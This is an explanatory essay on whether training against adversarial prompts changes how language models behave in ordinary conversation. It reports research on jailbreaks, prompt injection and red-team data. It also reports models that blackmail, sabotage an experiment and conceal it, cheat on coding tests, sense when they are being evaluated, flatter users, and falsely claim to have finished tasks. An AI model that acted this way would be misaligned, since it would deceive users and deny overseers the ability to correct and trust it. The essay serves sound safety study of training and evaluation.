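# Do behavioral fixes trained on adversarial prompts carry over to ordinary conversation?

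## How provoked failures become training data

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers then teach it to answer questions, follow instructions and avoid certain kinds of bad behavior. A released model may still flatter its users, abandon a correct answer when someone doubts it, help with something dangerous, or refuse a harmless request. The usual remedy is a behavioral fix, which is a change to the model, usually through further training, meant to make one unwanted behavior rarer.

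That training needs examples, and many come from people or programs trying to make the model fail. An adversarial prompt, also called an elicitation prompt, is written or selected because it is likely to provoke the unwanted behavior. Ordinary conversation is what users send in normal use, without any selection for hard cases. Developers train on adversarial prompts and hope that behavior also improves in ordinary conversation. That would require transfer, meaning a change in behavior on prompts of a kind that the training data did not contain.

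### The cycle

Human testers or automated programs write prompts that provoke the failure, and the developer collects the conversations in which the model failed. Someone then indicates the desired behavior by writing a good response or scoring the model's responses. The developer trains the model on these responses or scores, tests it again, and usually repeats the process.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes one such round, aimed at conversations with users in mental distress. The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad behavior in these conversations. More than 170 clinicians helped. Some wrote ideal responses to mental-health prompts, and others rated different models' responses. OpenAI then trained the model further and measured it again.

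Training data can also be made without anyone writing an ideal response. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes doing this for sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the evidence warrants. The researchers looked at real conversations about relationships, the topic with the largest number of sycophantic replies, and identified how people pushed Claude toward them, such as by criticizing its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. They built synthetic scenarios from these patterns. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's document on how the model should behave.

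Programs can write the prompts too. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) concerns prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for someone else. Human testers find such weaknesses, but they cannot produce enough attacks, or enough variety, for training. So OpenAI trained an attacking model against a group of defending models. The attacker earned reward for a successful attack, and the defenders earned it for resisting while still finishing their original task. Without the requirement to finish the task, a defender could earn reward by doing nothing. OpenAI then used the trained attacker to generate training material for GPT-5.6.

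### Three ways to train on the examples

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, explains the main methods. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a prompt with a good response and adjusts it to make each successive word of that response more likely. Because the model learns by imitation, a good response must be available before training.

Preference optimization uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, so the model also gets examples of what to avoid. Direct preference optimization, a common version, trains the model directly on these pairs. The older method first uses them to train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses.

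In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This method can explore responses that no human wrote. It can also reinforce flaws in the scoring, and a reward model's scores only approximate what people want.

The categories overlap because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds a reward model from comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the score that model gives. Lambert holds that RLHF generalizes far better across domains than supervised fine-tuning on instructions. His judgment is about broad training on many kinds of request, and it may not apply to training on a few thousand prompts that all provoke the same fault.

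### Why anyone provokes failures on purpose

Many serious failures are too rare in normal use to supply much training data. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 100,000 messages would then contain about ten, and the model would presumably handle some of those well. To collect a thousand failures this way, a developer would presumably have to review more than ten million messages. Writing difficult messages or searching for them is much quicker.

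Rare failures are hard to find in testing for the same reason. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays real past conversations with a new model. The paper notes that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of a million. The chance of seeing it is about one in ten. Adversarial prompts are therefore close to the only way to test for rare, severe harms.

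Selecting prompts that provoke failures produces a skewed sample. In its mental-health work, OpenAI chose test conversations that were highly likely to produce a bad response, and it warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Training examples chosen this way are skewed too, but the effects are harder to see than in testing because the model may pick up whatever else the selected prompts have in common.

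### A dataset from 2022

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released an early public example of such a collection with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. It contains 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models by 324 American crowdworkers. Red teaming means playing the adversary to find weaknesses, and red-team data is the resulting set of adversarial prompts and responses. Workers had loose instructions to "make the AI behave badly" on a topic of their choice, in a conversation of about four turns.

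At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. This doubled the chances of catching a failure, and each choice also produced a pair of replies labeled by which was worse. The researchers used these pairs to train a preference model, also called a reward model. They used its scores to pick the least harmful of sixteen candidate replies and, separately, to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. Among the models trained by reinforcement learning, larger ones were harder to attack. Picking among sixteen replies gave the most resistant models, though the researchers thought these were often harmless because they were evasive. The attackers in these tests came from the same crowd of workers and had the same instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how the models treated people who wanted help with a letter.

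A companion paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), combined 42,000 red-team comparisons with 44,000 from conversations in which workers asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful reply. Its preference model scores each reply. If two scores differ by Δ, the predicted probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring reply is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of 2 means about 88%.

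The mixture was necessary. A preference model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, meaning it tended to pick the reply people liked less. Training on both kinds largely fixed this. Bai and colleagues also found a problem with the red-team conversations, which got steadily worse because workers kept choosing the more harmful reply. They judged this "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior" and advised others to collect conversations that improve instead.

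The attacks also reflect the habits of the people who wrote them. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the collection, so a model trained on it gets many examples of harmful intent, but mostly in those workers' phrasing. Workers were paid by the piece, and some reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another and changing only the group and the first letter. No attacks used computer code, although the models had trained on code. The dataset also lacked at least one method that Ganguli and colleagues knew to be successful, which was asking the model to play a malevolent character.

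### Two prompts, one fault

The gap between adversarial prompts and ordinary conversation is easiest to see with sycophancy. Take two invented cases.

In one example, a user asks which country has the longest coastline, and the model correctly answers Canada. When the user asks "Are you sure?", the model apologizes and changes its answer to Indonesia.

In the other, a user sends six hundred words about a quarrel with a partner who canceled a weekend with the user's parents. The message also covers two earlier cancellations, a remark the partner made in the car, and the opinion of a friend who has never liked him. The user ends by asking how to make him see what he has done. The model replies that his behavior is manipulative and that the user deserves better. The model has only the user's account, and the user never asked whether the partner was in the wrong.

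| | Quiz question | Quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A sentence, then three words | Several hundred words |
| User messages needed | Two, with the pressure in the second | One can be enough |
| Pressure | Explicit: the user questions the answer | Implicit: the choice of details and the wording of the request |
| Is there a right answer? | Yes, and anyone can look it up | No single one, though some replies go well beyond the evidence |
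| The failure | Abandoning a correct answer | Passing judgment on an absent person |

Pressure here means anything that pushes the model toward an answer without giving evidence for it. "Are you sure?" is almost pure pressure, since it contains no information about coastlines. The quarrel is a less clear case because the user's details are some evidence, and a good reply has to use them while keeping in mind that the user chose which ones to include.

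*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with models openly giving in to users on claims that can be checked. Only 16 covered models subtly favoring a user's opinion through framing or omission, and a paper could count toward both. Researchers understandably prefer checkable claims, because a program can grade a million answers against a key, whereas grading a reply about a quarrel takes judgment. But people also talk to chatbots about their quarrels, and Anthropic found sycophancy in a quarter of Claude's conversations about relationships.

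### Learning the rule or learning the cue

Suppose a developer trains a model on five thousand exchanges like the one about coastlines. In each, the model first answers correctly, the user asks "Are you sure?", and the desired response is to politely stand by the answer. After training, the model stands by its answer every time.

Several lessons would produce that result. The model may have learned to change its mind only when the user offers a reason, which is roughly what the developer wanted. It may have learned to repeat a short factual answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" Or it may have learned never to back down. All of these lessons fit the five thousand examples perfectly, so only the model's existing inclinations could favor the intended one. They would lead to different behavior when a user points out a real mistake. None of them applies to the quarrel, since it contains no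 earlier answer for the model to defend. For that, the model would have to learn something broader, such as not endorsing more than the evidence supports.

A cue here is a feature that accompanies the right behavior in the training data but isn't the reason for it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, including real-world ones.

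*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with an experiment on restaurant reviews. The researchers built a training set of roughly 4,000 reviews, keeping only positive reviews that mentioned the ambiance and negative reviews that did not. The word "ambiance" therefore always indicated whether the diner liked the restaurant, and the model learned to predict a positive opinion whenever it appeared. To expose this shortcut, the researchers needed the reviews they had filtered out, such as a complaint about the ambiance.

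Models trained with reinforcement learning can still learn to rely on irrelevant cues. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), researchers planted a meaningless marker in factual questions, for which the model was learning to search the web. The model later ran needless searches on math problems that contained the marker. But when the researchers planted markers in math problems, for which the model was learning to run code, it ran almost no needless code on factual questions. A cue in the training data therefore makes a shortcut possible but not certain.

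Finding out which lesson a model has learned takes examples in which the rule and the cue give different answers. More data of the same kind would not settle it, and neither would a test made of new quiz questions, because the cue is present in those too. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) proposes another approach for cases where a few labeled examples fail to separate the intended rule from a misleading one, but a person could state the difference in a sentence. It builds such statements into the training.

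There are three views of what usually happens. The first is that a fix improves the model's behavior on exchanges resembling the training prompts but changes little elsewhere. The second is that a well-targeted fix carries over to ordinary conversation because the model learns something general enough to apply there. The third is that fixes do spread, but with unwanted side effects, such as refusing harmless requests or refusing to back down when the user is right.

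## The view that fixes stay close to their training prompts

Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a language model gains many abilities that no safety example involves. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) call the consequence mismatched generalization. A model might refuse a dangerous request in plain English but comply when the user rewrites it in an unusual format. The model learned to follow instructions in that format during pretraining, but its refusals do not extend there because the safety data did not include it.

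Wei and colleagues tested this on models including GPT-4 and an early Claude. They started with 32 harmful requests from the developers' own testing, half of them adapted from the red-team collection that Ganguli and colleagues published. Their new attacks got answers to all 32. Some of the attacks exploited a different weakness, the conflict between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. The models are more than three years old, and a determined attacker has little in common with an ordinary user. But the reasoning could apply to any behavioral fix, since each one trains on a limited set of prompts.

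### Training on honeypots

The best evidence for this view comes from Anthropic's attempts to repair a much more alarming fault. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described invented scenarios in which a model works as an agent, which means it can use tools such as email as well as reply. In one, the model reads in company emails that it is about to be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed him. The researchers had deliberately removed the ethical options for reaching the model's goal, which models generally preferred when they were available. A scenario like this, which gives the model a tempting chance to misbehave, is called a honeypot test.

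Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic tried to train the behavior away. They first trained on scenarios like those in the test, which consisted of three honeypots involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Claude generated tens of thousands of training scenarios, each giving the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI system. A model acting as judge kept only the transcripts in which the assistant declined. The researchers then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 with supervised learning on about 10,000 of these transcripts, totaling 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

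The average rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%, even though every training example showed the right decision in a situation very like the test. Part of the reason may be that Claude wrote the transcripts itself. It already declined most of the time, so examples of it declining contained little that was new.

The researchers next changed the assistant's responses but kept its decision the same. They generated new transcripts with extra instructions in the system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation starts. The most effective instructions were to oppose deception, admit uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. The researchers deleted these instructions before training, so the model learned only from the responses. In these transcripts, the assistant was more likely to discuss the ethics of its situation, whereas before it had often just ignored the temptation.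 Training on the new transcripts reduced misbehavior to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

The fix had worked, as measured by the honeypot scores. Kutasov and colleagues also used a held-out automated audit, in which one model investigates another. According to Anthropic's assessment of a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, the auditing model in these audits can write the system prompt and the user's messages, invent tools and their outputs, and rewind the conversation to try another approach. Several hundred starting instructions direct it to different kinds of possible misbehavior, and a model scores the resulting transcripts.

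Honeypot training did not reduce misbehavior in the audits. The audits could detect improvement, since a model trained on conversations advising users about ethical dilemmas did better on them. So the honeypot-trained models had apparently learned to handle honeypots, but this did not carry over to the wider range of situations in the audits.

### Losing the warning

Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of fix risky, even though the training removed nearly all of the blackmail, because it can make the test misleading. Suppose a model is generally willing to break rules when its goal is at stake, and does so in 22% of honeypot runs and in many situations that nobody has written a test for. Narrow training lowers the honeypot rate to 1% but doesn't change the model's behavior in the other situations. The developer now sees a reassuring result instead of a warning, although the fault is almost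 unchanged.

The developer needs scenarios of a different kind, because more honeypots of the same design would not restore the warning, just as new quiz questions cannot show which lesson a model learned from old ones. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for such scenarios after Anthropic reported progress on the blackmail tests. In one, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project lead has decided to go ahead. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. In one run it replaced a crucial file with zeros, so that the experiment did nothing, and then reported that everything had gone normally. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 8, though both told the team.

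Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they were searching for failures and had adjusted the scenario against particular models. The Claude results also don't show that honeypot training is narrow, since neither of those two models had received any. But Opus 4.5 had scored 0% on the older honeypots, so a perfect score on them did not mean the model would stay within its instructions in an unfamiliar scenario.

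Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from its training it misbehaves far more often than Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. This is consistent with honeypot training having narrow effects. The comparison is loose, though, because Anthropic also changed much else between these models, including other training data and the rewards it used in reinforcement learning.

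Comparisons with older models are evidence against this view. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports large improvements over earlier models in audits for several kinds of harmful action and for sycophancy. According to Anthropic, Haiku 4.5 had the best overall audit score of any Claude model until Opus 4.5 surpassed it. Honeypot training evidently did not stop these models from improving more broadly, although other parts of their training may have caused the improvement. The experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence because the researchers varied the extra training data and kept the starting model the same.

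A model could also learn from thousands of honeypots to behave well whenever a scenario looks staged. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognizing artificial scenarios grew stronger during training. For Opus 4.5, the company left out honeypot-like prompts and other material it suspected of encouraging this recognition. An early version of Opus 4.5 less often mentioned being tested, but by the end of training it did so about as often as Sonnet 4.5, so honeypot prompts cannot be the only cause. Anthropic no longer uses these honeypots as its primary evidence about the risk, because models so often say they may be in a test.

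### Falling back on pretraining

Kutasov and colleagues now think that a model that refuses dangerous requests in chat may still blackmail someone over email largely because its safety training did not cover situations like this, so it acted on habits from pretraining. They also considered two other explanations. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, or training for other skills might have had bad effects that spread.

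The vast majority of the safety training for the Claude 4 models was ordinary chat without tools. A prompt in which an AI agent discovers a plan to shut it down bears little resemblance to that training and reads much more like the opening of a science fiction story. Pretraining data includes plenty of these stories, many with badly behaved AIs. On this account, the model treats the prompt as a story and continues it the way such stories usually go.

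Two experiments support the account. In the first, the researchers changed the AI's name in the research sabotage scenario. Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, although it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. The model seems to have learned to behave well partly in response to the name Claude, a cue that has no bearing on whether sabotage is acceptable.

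In the second experiment, the researchers took a base model, which had only been through pretraining, and trained it on 14 million tokens of fictional stories in which an AI behaves well, followed by a generic set of chat transcripts. A comparison model received only the chat transcripts. The model trained on stories misbehaved significantly less in the honeypots, even though the stories did not target blackmail or the other temptations in the tests.

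This shows that story-like text can change how a model behaves as an agent. It is weaker evidence about what caused the fault, because a remedy can work even if its absence was not the cause. The researchers also observed that behavior kept improving during reinforcement learning, which they take as evidence against the first two explanations. But that run used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about whether training for coding or other skills had contributed to the problem.

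Wei and colleagues' account of mismatched generalization concerns abilities that safety training fails to cover. The fallback account from Kutasov and colleagues adds the claim that, in those gaps, the model behaves as similar characters do in its pretraining text. If they are right, gaps in the training data are most dangerous where those characters behave badly, and could be fairly harmless elsewhere.

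### From chat to tools

Researchers outside Anthropic have found a similar gap between how other companies' models behave in chat and as agents. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. They sent each request once as plain chat and once with tools available, including a tool that could change a student's grade. A program checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as asking for protected data or filling in a required approval field with "skip_approval".

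Their main measure is the share of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call once the model had tools:

unsafe share = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) ÷ (requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B, for instance, refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat. With tools, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, or 52%. This percentage excludes requests that the model did not refuse in chat, so a model cannot score badly just because it refuses less there.

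| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those with an unsafe call once tools were available |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low figure does not reflect good judgment.

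The comparison is flawed because the versions with tools also named particular tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. Compared with a neutral system prompt, one with safety reminders also cut the unsafe share for some models, from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen. Gemma, at least, seems able to apply its refusal training to tools when reminded to.

Gupta and colleagues then examined the models' internal activity and found a signal in each model that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in chat. The signal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and in all five a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. Restoring the signal to its chat level eliminated between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model. The models usually stopped calling tools altogether and seldom switched to a safer call. Refusal training therefore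 seems to carry over to the new setting in a weakened form, but the weakening explains only part of the failure.

A model can make a forbidden tool call and then refuse in its final message. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, counted how often this happened in six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Even with safety reminders in place, they found 219 cases, about 5% of the attempts. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 conversations and had already made a forbidden call in 211 of them.

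Some of these cases are less strange than they sound, because in most of the test's domains any call to a tool that retrieves sensitive data counted as forbidden. A model could look up records, see that they were private and decline to pass them on. It would still have opened the records, but refusing late doesn't show that its words and actions follow separate rules.

All of this shows that safety training on chats can fail to carry over to agents. Everyday chat, however, is closer to the training data, and Kutasov and colleagues consider chat-based safety data to have been sufficient while people used models mostly for chatting. Whether a fix trained on provocative chats carries over to ordinary chats is a separate question, and those two settings may well be more alike than chat and agentic work. The coastline exchange and the message about a quarrel differ in many ways, but in both a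 person is talking to an assistant, and neither resembles the start of a story about a rogue AI.

### What counts as a narrow fault

The honeypot experiments come from one laboratory, which used its own models, tests and written standard for good behavior. A model wrote the training scenarios, and the held-out audits were also simulations, so the finding that the fix did not spread is based on comparing one set of invented situations with another. In 2025 Anthropic knew of no real cases of this kind of misbehavior. By the following summer, Lynch and colleagues had cited one warning sign from actual use, an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

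Fine-tuning can also have very broad effects. In November 2025, as CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad if you teach it to cheat* reported, researchers from Anthropic and Redwood Research taught a model to cheat on coding exercises by passing the tests without solving the problems. In other settings, the model then sabotaged safety research and cooperated with hackers. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that when the training used only reinforcement learning, the model learned to cheat and sometimes found new ways to do it, but did not become more misaligned in general. Training a model on one kind of task therefore does not always have narrow effects, and the honeypot result alone cannot predict how far a fix for sycophancy would spread.

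Kutasov and colleagues think training directly on the prompts that cause trouble is sensible for a narrow fault, such as a weakness to one specific jailbreak. In that case the training prompts cover nearly the whole problem, so the fix doesn't need to carry over to other prompts. The researchers object to training directly on honeypots because they regard blackmail as one symptom of a much broader failure.

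It is hard to say which side of that line sycophancy falls on. Giving in to "Are you sure?" may be a habit specific to that question, which a few thousand examples could fix, or it may be one result of a general tendency to please.

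## The view that a well-aimed fix reaches ordinary users

If a model gives in to "Are you sure?" because of a general tendency to please, weakening that tendency in one kind of conversation should make it less sycophantic in others. On this view, a developer can find where a model goes wrong in real use, train it on difficult prompts based on those cases, and expect the benefit to reach people who never type anything like those prompts. The best evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which can see how their models behave with real users.

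### Sycophancy in a million conversations

Anthropic began its study of personal guidance with a random sample of one million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. Anthropic then used a language model to identify about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job, excluding requests for facts or general opinions. Health, careers, relationships and personal finance accounted for 76% of these conversations.

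Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded Claude's conversations for sycophancy, checking whether the assistant was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. By this measure, 9% of all conversations included sycophantic behavior, compared with 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In conversations about relationships, the assistant often agreed outright that someone absent from the conversation was in the wrong. It also helped some users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness at their request.

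Anthropic's percentages imply about 1,100 sycophantic conversations about relationships, a third of the total for all topics, which is why Anthropic chose that topic for training. Spirituality made up less than 5% of the guidance conversations, according to ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026), so it accounted for at most about 700 sycophantic ones. In some of those, Claude played a fortune teller and predicted what the user hoped to hear.

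Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Across all topics, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic thinks pushback makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral when it has heard only one side and is trying to be empathetic. Part of the difference may come from the grading, since a model can fail to keep its position only if someone challenges it. Most of the sycophancy occurred without pushback, because most conversations had none.

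These rates are unusually useful because they are for ordinary conversation. However, they depend on an automated grader, and the researchers checked its grades by hand for only a small number of conversations.

### Training on what users do

The scenarios Anthropic built from these findings were adversarial prompts, because they copied the kinds of pushback that had led Claude to give in. But Claude's users do criticize its first assessment or pile up details about a partner's faults, whereas nobody had met the honeypots' blackmail scenario in real life. A model that learned to handle only these kinds of pushback would still have learned something useful to many people.

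The grading may also have helped. Its standard was Anthropic's constitution, which calls for honesty and respect for the user's autonomy as well as frankness, so a response that contradicted the user on principle would presumably have scored badly. This should make the model less likely to learn never to back down, one of the unwanted lessons it could draw from the coastline examples.

Anthropic used this data in training two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It then tested them on real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. The conversations came from users who pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a response, which shares the conversation with the company. Each new model received part of each conversation and wrote the next response, which a grader judged.

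This technique is called prefilling, and Anthropic describes it as a stress test. The model reads the earlier replies as its own and tends to continue in the same direction to stay consistent. If Claude has already told a user that her partner is manipulative, for example, a new model has to notice the mistake and correct it, which is harder than answering well from the start.

On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The two new models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, also did better across personal guidance as a whole. When a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer after the user pushed back. Opus 4.7 said the texts themselves weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Another user wanted praise for their writing and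 then asked Claude to estimate their intelligence from it. Sonnet 4.6 gave a very flattering reply, while Mythos Preview said it didn't have enough information to judge.

The second example fits this view better, because the training scenarios were about relationships and the user asked about writing. Anthropic says the improvement generalized across domains.

### What else could explain the improvement

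Anthropic also says it cannot make causal claims about how much the new training data contributed, because many things change between one model and the next. It would need a comparison model trained the same way but without the relationship scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues had such comparisons in their experiments on Sonnet 4, so their evidence that honeypot training stays narrow is stronger than Anthropic's evidence that relationship training spreads.

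The improvement in other domains is therefore hard to interpret. Training on relationships may have taught Claude something general about sycophancy, but an unrelated change that made Opus 4.7 less sycophantic would also have produced an improvement everywhere. If sycophancy fell much more in relationships than in other domains, that would suggest the new data had an effect. Anthropic would still need the comparison model to show that the effect spread. Spirituality would be a good domain to check, since it had the highest rate of sycophancy and the new scenarios did not target it.

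The choice of test conversations also favors the newer models. Two models might each be sycophantic in 10% of conversations, but in different ones. If a developer tests both on conversations in which the older model failed, the newer model will look far better, even though a random sample would show no difference between them. Anthropic selected conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had failed, so some of the improvement may come from this selection. How much depends on how similar the models' weaknesses are.

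People who press a feedback button are also not a random sample of users. Their ratings may be a poor guide to sycophancy, because a flattered user has little reason to complain. In a separate analysis of 1.5 million conversations, Anthropic found that users tended to have a favorable view of exchanges that could undermine their judgment. A thumbs-up also shares the conversation, so the test can include responses that users liked, but it misses everyone who presses neither button.

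The halved rate comes from the stress test and does not apply directly to the 25% that Anthropic measured in ordinary conversations about relationships. Anthropic would have to repeat its original survey with the new models to find the new rate in ordinary use. The rate in ordinary use might have fallen by more than half, since most users do not start from a conversation that has already gone wrong, or by less than half, since the test concentrates on the older models' failures.

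Other tests of Opus 4.7 were less encouraging. According to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), the model's sycophancy scores in automated audits were very similar to those of earlier models, and expert testers still found it prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback."

Audits and stress tests had given conflicting results before. In an earlier post on users' wellbeing, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions in simulated conversations. But when Anthropic had Opus 4.5 continue real conversations from older models, it corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time. Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time, which Anthropic attributes to training that emphasized pushback, sometimes more than users liked. Anthropic had not limited this set to conversations that had gone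 wrong, so the percentages can't be compared with the later results. Still, they show that a model can do very well with simulated users and have trouble with real conversations, at least when it has to recover from another model's replies.

### Lower sycophancy in live use

OpenAI has measured how often a new model is sycophantic with its actual users, which the stress test leaves out. In spring 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because the update was sycophantic. It also adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in use, but considered this a more limited fix than further training. It trained the next generation directly against sycophancy.

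OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two kinds of test. The offline test used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad response. Lower scores are better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, and gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, scored 0.052, a reduction of 64%. The slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, scored 0.040.

The second test was an early A/B test, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users at the same time. OpenAI graded a random sample of responses from real conversations. Sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paid users. These figures are preliminary. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so the drop among free users could have been from 10% to about 3% or from 1% to about 0.3%.

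This is the clearest evidence that sycophancy can fall substantially in ordinary conversation. The A/B test also avoids two weaknesses of Anthropic's stress test, because nobody selected the conversations for earlier failures and the model did not have to continue another model's replies. But the test compares two models that differ in many ways besides their sycophancy training. And if the same grader supplied the training rewards and measured the results, some of the improvement may reflect that grader's biases.

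But OpenAI trained the model on conversations "representative of production data" (data from real use), not on adversarial prompts. It scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The model then did better in real use, where conversations were roughly like those in its training. This is a good argument for training on ordinary conversations when the fault is common enough to appear in them, but it provides little evidence about whether training on provoked failures would have worked as well.

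### A fix for deception

The same system card describes a fix for deception, which is a closer match to the question. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, sometimes falsely claimed to have finished tasks or taken actions. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive when it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. To reduce deception, the company trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some coding tasks needed a network connection that wasn't there. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the web browser or removed an image that the user was asking about.

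These tasks were adversarial in that they came from settings where earlier models had been especially deceptive. The model improved a great deal on similar tests. Its deception rate was 17% on impossible coding tasks, compared with 47% for o3. The rate was 11% instead of 61% with broken browsing tools, and 9% instead of 87% with missing images.

OpenAI also looked at a large set of conversations representative of real use. A monitor checked each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs of deception. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. That is a 56% reduction, compared with 64% to 90% on the tests that resembled the training tasks. One would expect this pattern if the fix reached ordinary conversation but worked best close to its training data.

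On a set of labeled examples, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive responses. Deception is probably rarer in ordinary conversations than in that set, so a larger share of the flags there would be false alarms, which could make the improvement look smaller than it was. For instance, if false alarms made up one percentage point of each model's flag rate, the real rates would have fallen from 3.8% to 1.1%, or by 71%.

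A more serious difficulty is that gpt-5-thinking was also the more capable model. A model that finishes more of its tasks has fewer chances to falsely claim that it did, so deception in real use might have fallen without any special training. That explanation works less well for the tests with missing images, because even a more capable model can't describe an image it hasn't received. For ordinary conversations, OpenAI's figures can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of greater ability.

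### Conversations with people in distress

OpenAI's October 2025 update gives a third set of figures from live use. The company estimated that ChatGPT's responses fell short of its standards 65–80% less often than those of the August 15 version of GPT-5 in conversations involving possible psychosis or mania, self-harm, or emotional reliance on the chatbot. The two models were less than two months apart, which leaves less room for unrelated changes than there was between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

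To make the estimate, OpenAI identified relevant conversations in its traffic and checked the responses against its written guides to good and bad behavior, counting any response that did not fully comply as a failure. The company separately ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, and had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 responses.

| Area | Failures on difficult test conversations, August to October | Reduction on that test | Estimated reduction in live traffic | Reduction by clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
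|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older baseline, so their column can't be used to check the others directly. They agreed with one another on whether a response was acceptable only 71–77% of the time. Still, they judged the new model better in all three areas, which suggests that the improvement was not just due to automated grading.

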